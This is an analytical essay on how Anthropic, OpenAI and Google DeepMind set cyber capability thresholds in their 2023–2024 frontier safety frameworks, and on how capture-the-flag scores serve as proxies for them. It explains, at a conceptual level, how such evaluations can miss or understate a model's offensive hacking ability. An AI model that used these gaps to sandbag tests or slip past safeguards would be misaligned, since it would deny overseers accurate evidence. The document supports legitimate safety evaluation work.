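# Were the first cyber capability thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set at the right level?

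## What a cyber capability threshold is and how it can be wrong

A cyber capability threshold is a level of skill at attacking computer systems, written down in advance, at which an AI developer says its model will need stronger safeguards. Companies set these thresholds in frontier safety frameworks, which explain how they will handle the most dangerous abilities of their most advanced models. The first detailed frameworks were Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (September 2023), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (December 2023) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (May 2024). OpenAI and Google DeepMind set thresholds for cyberattack, while Anthropic named the danger but set no specific threshold for it.

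Companies set thresholds in advance so that they can have safeguards ready when needed without imposing them too early. Safeguards cost money and get in the way of honest users, many of whom defend computer systems for a living. But many safeguards take time to build, as OpenAI noted, and a company that waits for the first disaster will not have them ready. The idea spread quickly, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 sixteen companies promised to set thresholds for severe risks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), a comparison of the three frameworks by a nonprofit that tests AI models.

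A threshold is well calibrated if it is set where the risk it guards against becomes high enough to justify the safeguards.

### The vocabulary of an attack

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in how it is set up, that lets an outsider do something the owner never meant to allow. An exploit is working code, or a procedure, that uses the flaw to gain unauthorised access or control. Many vulnerabilities are hard to exploit. OpenAI left the discovery of vulnerabilities out of the lowest level of its 2023 scale, reasoning that the harm at that stage comes from building an exploit and using it on a target.

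A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not know about, so no fix exists yet. Installing updates promptly usually protects against known flaws, but it does not help against a zero-day. This is one reason nearly every large developer treats the discovery of zero-day exploits as a sign of danger, according to *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which all three companies belong.

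Zero-days differ enormously in value because their targets do. The frameworks repeatedly refer to hardened targets, meaning systems with serious defences, but don't define how serious those defences must be. In 2023, OpenAI gave one example of an exploit against a hardened platform, which was taking over an iPhone without its owner tapping on anything. Such exploits are among the most difficult kinds to develop. Meta's framework used a far more ordinary standard, describing a well-protected company network as one with all updates installed and a second proof of identity required at login. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that the industry has little consensus on what "best practice" security means.

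An intrusion usually runs through several stages, which security specialists call the kill chain. The attacker studies the target, then gains a first foothold through an exploit or by deceiving an employee. The attacker then gains more rights on that machine (privilege escalation), moves to other machines on the network (lateral movement) and tries to stay unnoticed until they have stolen the data or disabled the equipment. Help with one stage is of little use to an attacker who is stuck at another. The Frontier Model Forum therefore advises developers to look for bottlenecks, the stages that hold most attackers back today, and to ask whether a model removes them.

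Cyber evaluations commonly use two kinds of test, capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges and cyber ranges. In a CTF challenge, the solver proves success by recovering a hidden string, the flag, from a deliberately vulnerable system. A computer can mark the result, so developers can run hundreds of these challenges. They are also artificial in that the solver knows there is a flag and that the task is to find it. A cyber range is a simulated network in which a model must chain together many steps of an intrusion. Ranges are more realistic, though the Frontier Model Forum warns that a range without defenders may still not capture what happens in a real network.

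### How much harm the frameworks were written for

Anthropic wrote its policy for catastrophes, which it defined as destruction on the order of thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. OpenAI's first definition was similar, with the same dollar figure, but it referred to severe harm to or the death of "many individuals". The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), specified the death or grave injury of thousands of people. Google DeepMind gave no figure in 2024. In the April version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the cyber threshold depends on additional harm "at severe scale", again without a figure.

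Ordinary cybercrime falls far below this. It would take ten thousand attacks, each costing a company $20 million, to add up to $200 billion. Lawmakers have set a much lower threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European rules, covers harm that includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident.

The frameworks don't settle whether the harm from many small attacks should be added together. In a 2025 document, OpenAI said that it tracks only risks whose harm is immediate or cannot be remedied, which suggests a single disaster. But in the same document it explains the High level for cyber, the lower of its two thresholds, by the danger that models will automate existing attacks and multiply their volume, which suggests many small ones. The Frontier Model Forum lists this among its open questions. The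 choice affects calibration because someone who adds up small attacks will see the risk rising well before someone who waits for a single large one.

The companies also had to say what they were comparing the model with. Uplift is the extra ability or speed that a person gains from a model, compared with working without it. Anthropic measured the added risk against search engines and textbooks, OpenAI against the tools and resources of about 2021, and Google, in 2026, against a world without generative AI. These baselines are close to one another, and they have a common effect: a developer cannot excuse its own model by pointing out that a rival's is just as dangerous. (At least not at this step. Both OpenAI and Google allow rivals' models to count later, when they decide how strong the safeguards must be.)

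### From threat to safeguards

Every framework of this kind relies on a chain of five links. Suppose, for example, a developer fears a criminal gang with no security training that wants to cut off the water supply of several large cities at once.

That fear is the first link, the threat. A usable description of a threat covers who attacks, what they attack, how they do it and what harm results. The second link is the threshold, a sentence about what a model can do. Our developer writes, "The model can guide an untrained person into the control system of a water utility." Google set its thresholds, which it calls Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), in roughly this way. It identified the main ways a model could cause harm and then the minimal set of abilities the model would need to do so.

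A developer could instead set a threshold for the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure but a poor indicator of danger. Limiting the risk itself would be the most direct choice, but nobody can estimate the yearly probability of such an attack with much confidence. The Frontier Model Forum presents capability thresholds as a compromise between these two, and most of its members have adopted them.

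The third link is the proxy evaluation, a test whose score stands in for an ability that the developer cannot measure directly, such as whether a gang could use the model to attack a real waterworks. For example, the developer might pick a set of CTF challenges and decide that 60% is a worrying score. OpenAI calls such a score an "indicative threshold" and supplements its automated tests with slower work such as probing by human experts. It tests versions of a model that hardly ever refuse, with the best available tools, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of the model. It still treats the result as a lower bound, since someone may later find a better method.

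Google DeepMind built a margin into this link. In 2024 Google planned to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of further training. Effective compute combines a model's size, its data and improvements in method. Google wanted tests that a model would pass before it came within one such interval of the CCL. It later called this early mark an alert threshold. A model that crosses the alert threshold may soon reach the CCL, but crossing it does not show that the model has already done so. Under the 2026 version, Google then assesses how close the model is, analyses the risk and draws up a response plan, which will usually include safeguards.

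The fourth link is the determination, the developer's decision about a particular model. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results, forms what the company calls a holistic judgment and makes a recommendation, and the leadership decides. Besides deciding that a model is above or below the threshold, a developer may find that it cannot show the model to be below it, and take precautions for that reason alone. OpenAI took this position on an unreleased model, Astra, when it announced on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out abilities at Critical, its highest level. Such a statement describes the limits of the evidence and is not a finding that the model had reached that level.

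The last step is to apply safeguards, which include training a model to refuse harmful requests, watching accounts for misuse, restricting access to people the company has vetted, and preventing theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system). Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, a model at High needs such safeguards before deployment, and a model at Critical needs them during development. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause training or delay a release if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities.

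Each link can break separately:

| Link | The invented example | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | An untrained gang attacks water supplies | The real attackers are skilled teams, and they go for hospitals |
| Threshold | The model can guide an untrained person into a utility's control system | The danger to water supplies rises sooner, when the model merely makes trained criminals ten times faster |
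| Proxy evaluation | A score of 60% on CTF challenges | The model met the solutions in its training data and scores 80% with little real skill |
| Determination | A committee weighs the scores and the experts' reports | The evidence is convincing, but a launch is near and the committee votes no |
| Safeguards | Refusals and account monitoring | The committee votes yes, and users get round the refusals within a day |

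Only the second row shows a badly placed threshold. Rewording the threshold would not have fixed the test, the vote or the refusals. The first row is less clear, because a developer who imagines the wrong attacker will often write the wrong threshold. But the threshold about water utilities might be exactly right for gangs and not apply to hospitals, in which case the developer can keep it and needs to add a second one. Real frameworks have a similar gap. The Frontier Model Forum observes that they concentrate on low-skilled attackers and generally do not discuss the expert, well-funded groups that may be able to do the most harm.

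### Too high, too low, too vague

A threshold is too high if the risk of severe harm rises materially before a model reaches it, because the safeguards then arrive late. A threshold is too low if models reach it while that risk is still small, because the developer then burdens honest users for little gain in safety. In the example, the threshold would be too low if utilities could switch to manual valves within minutes, so a gang inside the control system would achieve almost nothing. A threshold is too vague if competent assessors with the same evidence disagree about whether a model has met it.

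A threshold can be both vague and misplaced, because vagueness concerns whether people can tell where the threshold sits, while the first two faults concern its position. A vague threshold can be read as any of a range of levels. If the risk has already risen at the bottom of that range, the threshold is too high on any reading. If the risk rises somewhere within the range, nobody can say whether the threshold is too high or too low until somebody settles on a reading. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post on the 2025 version, calls the High level for cyber vague and also raises the worry that it depends on "automating" attacks, when models might help human attackers enormously before they automate anything. The post describes the stakes as fairly low, though, for models that a company runs on its own servers, since the company can withdraw them once it notices misuse.

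A precisely defined threshold can still be set at the wrong level. In 2023, Anthropic defined a threshold for a danger other than cyberattack, a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help, partly as a 50% success rate on a list of tasks. Two assessors with the same results could hardly disagree about whether a model had reached 50%, but the danger might begin at a much lower or higher rate.

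Test results can also mislead people about whether a threshold was set at the right level. If a model passes every cyber evaluation, the company releases it and no catastrophe follows, the threshold was not necessarily too low. The model may have reached only the test score used as a proxy for the threshold. OpenAI says that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a new level, but that passing them does not establish that it has. Alternatively, the model may have reached the threshold and the safeguards may have worked. A threshold can also wrongly look too high. If testers give a model poor tools, it scores badly, and criminals with better tools then do great damage with it, the threshold will look too high even though the model had passed it long before.

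The right level for a threshold can also change over time. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that a model that first needed its stricter AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards might later drop to the level below if defences against cyberattack improved. A threshold that was too low by 2026 could in principle have been right when the company set it. OpenAI called its own first levels "speculative". A fair verdict must separate what the companies could have known in 2023 and 2024 from what the models later did.

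## The thresholds written in 2023 and 2024

By October 2024 the three companies had published four documents that dealt with cyberattacks. These were the three original frameworks and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which replaced the company's first version that month.

| Who and when | Level | What the model can do | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | ASL-3 (misuse) | Substantially raises the risk of deliberate catastrophe of any kind | Strong protection against theft; expert testing before release |
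| | ASL-4 (early guess) | Makes AI the main national security risk in an area such as cyberattacks | Undecided |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Medium | Makes attackers much more productive, for example more than twice as fast | OpenAI may release the model |
| | High | Builds high-value exploits against hardened targets alone, or carries out a detailed attack plan alone | No release until safeguards bring the risk down to Medium |
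| | Critical | Builds zero-day exploits for all software alone, or plans and executes new kinds of attack on hardened targets | No further development until safeguards bring the risk down to High |
| Google, May 2024 | Cyber autonomy level 1 | Fully automates opportunistic attacks on weakly defended organisations | A response plan, with the safeguards still to be chosen |
| | Cyber enablement level 1 | Enables an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks | The same |
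| Anthropic, October 2024 | "Cyber Operations" (no threshold) | Significantly enhances or automates sophisticated destructive attacks | Investigation and testing |

### Anthropic's two policies

In 2023 Anthropic used a single definition of ASL-3 for every kind of misuse. A model reached ASL-3 if access to it would substantially raise the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, whether by giving more people dangerous abilities, making attacks cheaper or enabling new methods. This definition covers cyberattacks as well as biological weapons. But it describes a rise in risk, which engineers can't test for until someone specifies which abilities would cause it.

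Anthropic planned to define its thresholds one field at a time and started with biology. For each field, it would describe who might attack what and how likely that was, decide which new abilities would push the risk from those threats past an unacceptable level, and choose tests for those abilities. For cyber, it said only that it expected to do this work with experts "in the near future", before the risks became substantial. It added that there was disagreement about every layer of the work, including which threats to worry about.

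Anthropic's 2023 policy did include some hacking, under the threshold for a model that could copy itself and survive without human help. The policy listed five sample tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours. Three involved attacks: a fake website that collects access keys, a worm that spreads across almost undefended machines, and a break-in through a basic flaw in a web service. A model passed a task by succeeding once in ten tries, so elementary hacking could have helped a model reach ASL-3. But Anthropic chose these tasks to test whether a model could operate on its own, and a pass would reveal little about how useful the model was to a criminal.

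Anthropic also made an early guess about ASL-4. At that level, AI would have become the primary source of national security risk in a major area, and cyberattacks were one of the company's two examples. Security professionals talking about cybersecurity would mainly mean attacks that AI had assisted or carried out. Anthropic suggested a related criterion, that releasing such a model without safeguards could cause millions of deaths. These descriptions differ greatly for cyber, because AI could plausibly play a part in most cyberattacks even if those attacks killed hardly anyone, and the guess left unclear which description would take precedence. Anthropic expected to rewrite the guess, and promised to define ASL-4 properly before training an ASL-3 model.

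The requirements for an ASL-3 model were much more specific than the definition of ASL-3. Anthropic had to protect the model well enough that non-state groups, including criminals, were unlikely to steal it and states could do so only at significant expense. Before release, world-class experts had to try and fail to get the model to help cause a catastrophe, and Anthropic expected this testing to take at least many dozens of hours per topic. Cybersecurity was a required topic for every ASL-3 model, so cyber experts would have had to test even a model that reached ASL-3 only because of its knowledge of biology.

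That changed in October 2024. Anthropic stopped assigning whole models to levels and tied its safeguards to particular abilities, so the company now had to show that it could withstand attempts to misuse "the capability in question". It set thresholds for two abilities, helping people with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and automating AI research. Cyber went onto a separate list of abilities that needed investigation and might need stronger safeguards. It was the only entry. (The company also demoted self-replication from a threshold to a checkpoint that would prompt further testing, so the hacking tasks lost their power to trigger ASL-3 as well.)

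Anthropic's entry for "Cyber Operations" reads much like a threshold. It describes the ability to significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive attacks, for example by discovering new chains of zero-day exploits or running large intrusions that are hard to detect. But a model that could do these things would not trigger any safeguards, because the company considered both the exact level and the right response unclear. It promised to consult experts, consider restricted or staged access, document notable results, and run tests before or after release. A promise to test after release is weak, because the public may already have the model when the company learns what it can do.

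The lack of a cyber threshold also shifted the burden of proof. For weapons and AI research, Anthropic had to make the case that a model was safely below the threshold, or else act as though the model had crossed it. Anthropic did not have to make such a case for a model's cyber abilities.

Anthropic did have a working cyber threshold outside its policy. *Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, 2024) compares the 2023 policy with British government guidance. It notes that the Claude 3 model card, which describes the model and its test results, includes a separate cyber evaluation with a specific ASL-3 boundary. The October 2024 policy contained no such boundary.

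### OpenAI's four levels

Of the three companies, only OpenAI wrote a graded scale for cyber capabilities. At the Low level, a model helps an attacker only with work that involves no programming, such as translating messages or picking out the useful parts of stolen documents. OpenAI accepted that this work slows attackers considerably, but thought the skills were so common that a model's help with them would change little.

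OpenAI left vulnerability discovery out of Low and out of its examples at Medium. Discovery first appears at High, where the model must also turn the flaws it finds into exploits. A model that was very good at finding flaws but very poor at exploiting them could therefore have stayed near the bottom of the scale.

A model reaches OpenAI's Medium threshold if it makes people who already attack computers sufficiently faster at key tasks, such as turning a known exploit into an attack, moving through a network, finding valuable information or staying unnoticed. OpenAI gave ">2x time saved" as an example of a large enough gain, which presumably means doing the task in less than half the time. It did not say which operators the testers should time or on how many of the tasks the gain had to appear. It reasoned that attacking systems is a scarce skill that people mostly learn from experience, so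 a model that replaced or accelerated a professional would improve attacks or increase their number.

One of the two ways a model could reach High was to find and develop proofs of concept for high-value exploits against hardened targets without human intervention. (A proof of concept is code that shows an exploit works, usually less polished than a real weapon.) OpenAI considered such exploits scarce and easy to put into mass use, so a model that produced them would remove an obstacle for attackers of many skill levels. It explicitly excluded weaker abilities to find flaws, which attackers could already buy cheaply, so a model could find many ordinary flaws without getting any closer to High.

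The other way for a model to reach High was to carry out a whole operation alone after a human had supplied a detailed strategy. The operation had to involve "the above tasks", and the difficulty depends heavily on what that phrase covers. If it means building exploits against hardened targets, this way is at least as hard as the first. If it means the tasks listed under Medium, a model that could follow a plan through an ordinary company's network would qualify. The text fits both readings, and OpenAI's explanation doesn't settle which is right. OpenAI wrote only that end-to-end execution would dramatically increase the quality or quantity of professional attacks.

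A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold if, given only a goal, it can devise and execute new strategies against hardened targets, or if it can develop working zero-day exploits of every severity "across all software projects". OpenAI feared that a single person with such a model could cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own. Taken literally, "all software projects" would keep a model below this version of Critical if it failed on one obscure program. By August 2026, OpenAI was using a Critical threshold that referred instead to "many hardened real-world critical systems".

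OpenAI then scored each model twice, once without safeguards and once with them. It could release a model only if the score with safeguards was Medium or below, and could develop it further only if that score was High or below. A model that scored High without safeguards could therefore still be released if measures such as refusals, monitoring or restricting access to trusted customers lowered its score to Medium or below. Protection against theft depended on the score without safeguards, which makes sense because a thief could remove the safeguards.

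The same rules applied to forecasts, which made them quite demanding. In one of its two worked examples, OpenAI imagined that its staff discover a much better way of prompting a model and conclude that a model still in training will reach Critical for cyber within six months. In this example, the company stops training that model until it has safeguards that would keep the risk at High, and protects the model against the new attackers who would want to steal it.

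OpenAI had not yet worked out how to tell whether a model had reached High or Critical. Because the levels were still speculative, it left the details of testing to a sample scorecard, which listed four cyber tests with placeholder letters instead of percentages. One used multiple-choice questions drawn from professional security testers' reports, and another asked the model to recover the meaning of deliberately obscured code. The other two measured how much a model's help improved people's results, one in finding bugs in badly configured servers and the other in a hacking competition. All four illustrated a model at Low, and none would have shown whether a model could take over a fully updated phone by itself.

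### Google DeepMind's two levels and its safety buffer

Google set two parallel thresholds. A model reaches one of them, cyber autonomy level 1, when it can fully automate opportunistic attacks on organisations with "a limited security posture". Opportunistic attackers target whatever victims they can find. Google pointed out that individuals with little expertise can already carry out such attacks, but worried that automation would make the attacks far cheaper and let attackers run them at scale.

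A model reaches cyber enablement level 1 when it can enable an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks, such as those that disrupt critical national infrastructure. According to Google, these attacks currently take significant expertise and effort at many stages, and a model might help an amateur with the difficult ones. Google did not define "amateur" or say how much of the work the amateur could leave to the model. It did specify that a model's abilities include whatever reasonably foreseeable further training and added software could bring out, so a poor score from the bare model would not be enough to show that it is below the threshold.

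Google wanted its early-warning tests to catch a model at least one testing interval before it reached either level, which meant a sixfold increase in effective compute or three months of fine-tuning. (By Google's rough estimate, six times the effective compute corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large.)

Suppose a model would reach the CCL at 600 units of effective compute. It must then pass the early-warning tests by the time it reaches 100 units. In the worst case, the testers examine it at 99 units, when it just fails, and test it again after a sixfold increase, at 594 units. The model now passes, but it needs only about 1% more effective compute to reach the CCL. The scheme gives a warning before the model reaches the CCL, but it doesn't leave a reliable amount of time to prepare.

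In 2023 Anthropic had also wanted a sixfold buffer, but it tested after every fourfold increase so that training could continue safely while the tests ran. In the same unlucky case, it would have tested the model again at 396 units, and the model could still have grown by half before reaching the dangerous level. The buffer did not apply to cyber, because Anthropic had no cyber threshold to measure it from. In 2024 Anthropic dropped the fixed sixfold buffer because, it said, the science of evaluation was too immature to predict the right size. OpenAI promised to test at every doubling and named no fixed buffer.

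All these intervals depend on ability growing fairly smoothly with effective compute. If a model's hacking skill jumped suddenly, it could pass the early-warning level and reach the CCL between two rounds of tests. The three-month rule covers improvements in fine-tuning, but calendar time is a rough measure of those, since a good new technique can appear at any time. However, Anthropic found that testing as often as every three months made its teams rush out tests when they should have been improving them, so it moved to six months.

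If a model scored high enough to pass the early-warning tests, Google would write a response plan. If the right safeguards weren't ready, it would either pause development or deployment, or introduce extra procedures, which might be no more than more precise tests. Google also drew up five levels of protection against theft and four levels of control over use. But it had not yet matched these levels to the CCLs, so a reader in 2024 could not tell which would apply to a model that could black out a city. Google called the framework exploratory and aimed to have it working by early 2025, which it estimated would be "well before these risks materialize".

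### Autonomy, expert productivity and help for amateurs

The companies measured different things, so a model could do very well on one measure without improving on the others. Three hypothetical models illustrate this.

The first hypothetical case is a model that makes a skilled intruder three times as fast but can do nothing unattended. OpenAI would have rated it Medium and could have released it. It would have reached neither of Google's levels, because the intruder is not an amateur and the model does not automate a complete attack. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, the outcome would have depended on whether faster experts made a catastrophe substantially more likely, which the company had not yet studied for cyber. Help for experts therefore triggered no definite safeguards at any of the three companies, even though OpenAI had explained why such help was dangerous.

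A model that breaks into thousands of small businesses on its own because they haven't installed their updates would match Google's autonomy level almost word for word. It would not have reached OpenAI's High level by building exploits, since its victims are not hardened. It might have done so by carrying out an operation, depending on how one reads "the above tasks". Anthropic would have had to decide whether thousands of small losses amounted to a catastrophe.

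The third model can't attack anything alone, but it can guide a novice through an attack on the power grid and correct each mistake. It reaches Google's enablement level. But both versions of OpenAI's definition of High require the model to work without human intervention, so the same model could have stayed at Medium, and OpenAI's rules would have allowed its release. OpenAI's leadership might well have stopped the release anyway, but the written level would not have required them to. OpenAI gave much more weight to helping novices in biology, where helping someone with basic training create a known threat was enough for High.

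These differences make it hard to rank the thresholds from low to high. Google's autonomy level has the easiest targets, but it requires full automation. Its enablement level allows the human to do some of the work but requires a very severe result. OpenAI's Medium was probably the easiest to reach, but it carried no restriction on release, so OpenAI's first cyber threshold with real consequences was High.

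### What early critics thought

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, reviewed the framework in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* in December 2023. He thought the cyber levels were in good shape relative to the others, but found the framework as a whole very vague. He presumed that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, was already at Medium.

Mowshowitz's main complaint was that the Critical levels, including the one for cyber, seemed too high. He wanted "all software projects" changed to a majority of them, or even a substantial percentage, and OpenAI later moved in that direction by changing the wording to "many" critical systems. He argued that a model at Critical as written might be able to take control of much of the world's computing, so a company that stopped only on reaching that level would already have built the dangerous model. He therefore wanted development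 to stop as soon as further training might plausibly take a model to Critical, and he objected to letting safeguards lower the score of a model in training. OpenAI's rules partly met his point about timing because they covered forecasts, but he and OpenAI did disagree about the safeguards.

Mowshowitz was less sure about High. He imagined a future model that, with their continued help, lets many people of ordinary skill use high-value exploits for the first time. Because it needs that help, the model would fall short of High. He did not think it obvious that a company could responsibly release it, even though defenders would have it too, and he saw particular danger in a big jump in capability that reached attackers and the defenders of key systems on the same day. This is his strongest point about cyber because it identifies a specific kind of harm that the wording does not cover. He also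 argued that High must be too high because it was so close to Critical, but that follows only if Critical was not too low, as he believed.

He was mostly comfortable with releasing a model that exactly reaches Medium, but definitely not with releasing one that has merely failed to reach High in a company's own tests. No small team can get as much out of a model as the whole internet will after release, so he wanted companies to set their thresholds with a margin for capabilities that testers would miss.

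Anthropic had no cyber threshold to criticise, so Anderson-Samways and colleagues assessed its general definitions of AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and concluded in March 2024 that they were probably too high. They looked at how much risk other industries accept of accidents that kill at least a thousand people. The maximum ranged from one such accident in 10,000 years to one in 10 billion years, depending on the industry. They interpreted Anthropic's guess at ASL-4 as the point where the risk from AI misuse equals the risk that exists without AI. For biology, research put the existing risk at around one catastrophe per century, so ASL-4 would begin at a risk a hundred times greater than the most lenient industry accepted. They tentatively proposed setting ASL-4 within the range that other industries accept, and ASL-3 at a risk a hundred times lower.

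That calculation is for biology and doesn't transfer easily to cyber. Someone would have to estimate how often hackers would kill a thousand people at once without help from AI, and there is little basis for such a number. Their objection to measuring AI against a moving baseline does apply directly to cyber. If human hackers became twice as destructive, AI would make up a smaller share of the total danger, so a model could stay below ASL-4 while adding just as much harm as before.

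Anderson-Samways and colleagues also asked companies to set separate levels for biological and cyber misuse instead of one for misuse in general. Seven months later Anthropic separated the two, but it set a threshold only for biological misuse.

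## Capture-the-flag scores as a measure of the thresholds

The three companies published their first frameworks before they had settled how to measure dangerous cyber abilities, so they needed proxies. A popular one is the capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that scores on these challenges rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% in November for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model built for long programming tasks. The second score means that the model solved roughly three quarters of a set of puzzles when it had a dozen tries at each. It doesn't measure how close the model was to a dangerous level of ability.

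### How a CTF evaluation works

A tester gives the model a task description, any accompanying files and access to the vulnerable system. The model works from a computer with common hacking tools installed. A program called a harness or scaffold passes the model's commands to that computer and returns the results. The model reads them and chooses its next command, continuing until it submits a flag or reaches its turn limit.

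Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024), in *Cybench*, describe a challenge built around a login page that asks for a password and a one-time code. The supplied files give the password away, and a programming error lets the solver get past the code. The model has to notice both mistakes and combine them. A program then compares the submitted flag with the right answer and awards one point or none, so a model that finds the first mistake and misses the second gets the same score as one that finds neither. (Zhang and colleagues also ran a version with guiding questions, which gives partial credit.)

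Testers often let a model try each challenge several times and count it as solved if any attempt succeeds. Researchers call this score pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that solves a challenge 10% of the time has about a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts, and 72% in twelve. With a 1% chance per attempt, it has an 11% chance over twelve. Extra attempts raise the score only on challenges that the model solves sometimes but not always.

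Counting the best of many attempts is fair for some attacks but not for others. Someone developing an exploit on their own copy of a program can fail a thousand times unnoticed and needs to succeed only once, whereas someone inside a bank's network risks alerting the bank with each failure.

OpenAI's method is also ambiguous. For its April 2025 models o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI ran every challenge 16 times and reported pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts" (attempts). If a model solves a challenge in only one of its 16 attempts, a random 12 of them will include the success three times out of four, so the usual calculation gives the model 0.75 of a point. If OpenAI picks the most favourable 12, the model gets the full point. This matters little when comparing models that OpenAI scored in the same way, but it makes the absolute scores harder to interpret.

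### Cybench and the difficulty of the challenges

A CTF score also depends on which challenges are in the set. In August 2024, Zhang and colleagues at Stanford University released Cybench, a public collection of 40 tasks from four professional-level competitions held between 2022 and 2024. The tasks cover six areas, including cryptography, web security and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code).

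Competition organisers assign points to challenges before anyone has tried them, so points are a subjective guide to difficulty. Zhang and colleagues instead measured difficulty by the time the fastest human team took to solve each task, which ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes.

Eight models each had one attempt at each of 40 tasks, with a limit of 15 turns. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved seven tasks (17.5%) and GPT-4o solved five (12.5%). The models succeeded on 73% of the tasks that had taken the fastest humans up to 11 minutes, and on none that had taken longer. This cutoff is more informative than the overall scores because it shows roughly what kind of problem the models could not solve.

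The scores were sensitive to the number of attempts and the software the models were given. With three attempts instead of one, GPT-4o caught up with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and both scored 17.5%. When they were also given a fuller version of the command line, Claude rose to 20% and GPT-4o fell to 10%. These differences amount to only a few tasks, because each of the 40 tasks is worth 2.5 percentage points.

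Published solutions are another problem, because a model may have seen them in its training data. Zhang and colleagues mention an earlier evaluation based on a student-run competition, in which a version of Claude 3 beat the median human score in the 2022 finals. It scored zero in the 2023 finals, which took place after its training data ended. The 2023 finals may have been harder, but the drop to zero suggests that much of the model's earlier success came from memory. Cybench uses recent tasks for this reason.

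### OpenAI's scores from 2024 to 2025

OpenAI publishes its CTF results in system cards, the reports that accompany its models. One of its own security experts classifies each challenge as high-school, collegiate or professional level. Challenges at the upper two levels must have solutions that chain at least two exploitation steps and can't be copied from a textbook. The dashes in the table mark levels that OpenAI left out when it compared 27% with 76%.

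| Model | Task set | Attempts counted | High school | Collegiate | Professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | Before July 2025 | 10 | 19% | 0% | 1% |
| o1 (2024) | Before July 2025 | 12 | 46% | 13% | 13% |
| o4-mini (April 2025) | Before July 2025 | 12 | 80% | 55% | 41% |
| o3 (April 2025) | Before July 2025 | 12 | 89% | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Rebuilt | Probably 12 | – | – | 27% |
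| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | Rebuilt | 12 | – | – | 76% |

The first four rows are only roughly comparable, because OpenAI's tests varied. The number of attempts rose from ten to twelve between GPT-4o and o1, which is far too small a change to explain the rise from 1% to 13%. OpenAI may also have changed the set of challenges, since it counted 172 in four categories for GPT-4o but described the set for o3 as "over 100", with a fifth category for miscellaneous problems. OpenAI tested o1 with its safety training in place and allowed up to 60 rounds of tool use per attempt, and o1 did no better than its preview version, which had scored 50%, 25% and 16%. For o3, OpenAI reported only runs without web access, so that the model could not look up the answers. These differences fall far short of explaining the rise from 1% to 59% on professional challenges in less than a year. OpenAI attributed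 o3's gain over its predecessors to better tool use and an ability to benefit from longer attempts.

The score then falls from 59% for o3 to 27% for GPT-5, a newer model, but OpenAI had changed the test in between. In July 2025 it added more recent challenges, balanced the types at each level and removed challenges that were trivial or "failed to test meaningful cyber capabilities". The six rows therefore don't form a single trend, and the drop isn't evidence that OpenAI's models got worse at hacking.

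Irregular, a security company then called Pattern Labs, ran its own challenges on GPT-5 and o3. OpenAI reported in August that GPT-5 had solved several that o3 had failed. GPT-5's average success rate in simulated network attacks was 49%, against 29% for o3. Even so, Irregular's *Evaluating GPT-5's Cybersecurity Capabilities* describes GPT-5 as short of "a dependable offensive security tool".

The scores in the last two rows are probably comparable. Both come from after the rebuild, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) lists no later change to the CTF set, except that OpenAI would now concentrate on professional challenges because models had improved so much. OpenAI did not name the level when it published the 27% figure, but presumably it compared scores for the same level. GPT-5-Codex, a programming version of GPT-5, scored 50% in between.

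The two models differed mainly in how long they could keep working. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and hacking tools produce a lot of text. When OpenAI tested GPT-4o in 2024, some attempts failed because the model printed large files that filled its window. OpenAI trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to carry its work from one window to the next, which it calls compaction, and let the model use up to ten windows in these tests. OpenAI named this ability to handle long tasks as one of the main causes of the higher cyber scores.

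Irregular also tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and found no improvement over GPT-5. The newer model solved 9 of 17 medium challenges and none of the 6 hard ones, while GPT-5 had solved 11 medium and 1 hard. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's result, because Irregular used different challenges and did not have time to make full use of compaction. Together, the two results suggest that much of the rise from 27% to 76% came from persistence and rather little from better insight into how systems break. Persistence still matters, because an attacker who never tires or loses track of the task is more dangerous, and a criminal could build the scaffold that Irregular lacked the time to use fully.

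A single model can also look weak or strong depending on the competition. Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025) entered GPT-5 in live CTF events. It finished 25th in one of the hardest of the year, ahead of 93% of the human competitors and one place behind the team ranked third in the world. Yet the same model scored 27% on OpenAI's set. The two results can't be converted into each other, because a ranking depends on the other entrants and a percentage depends on who chose the puzzles.

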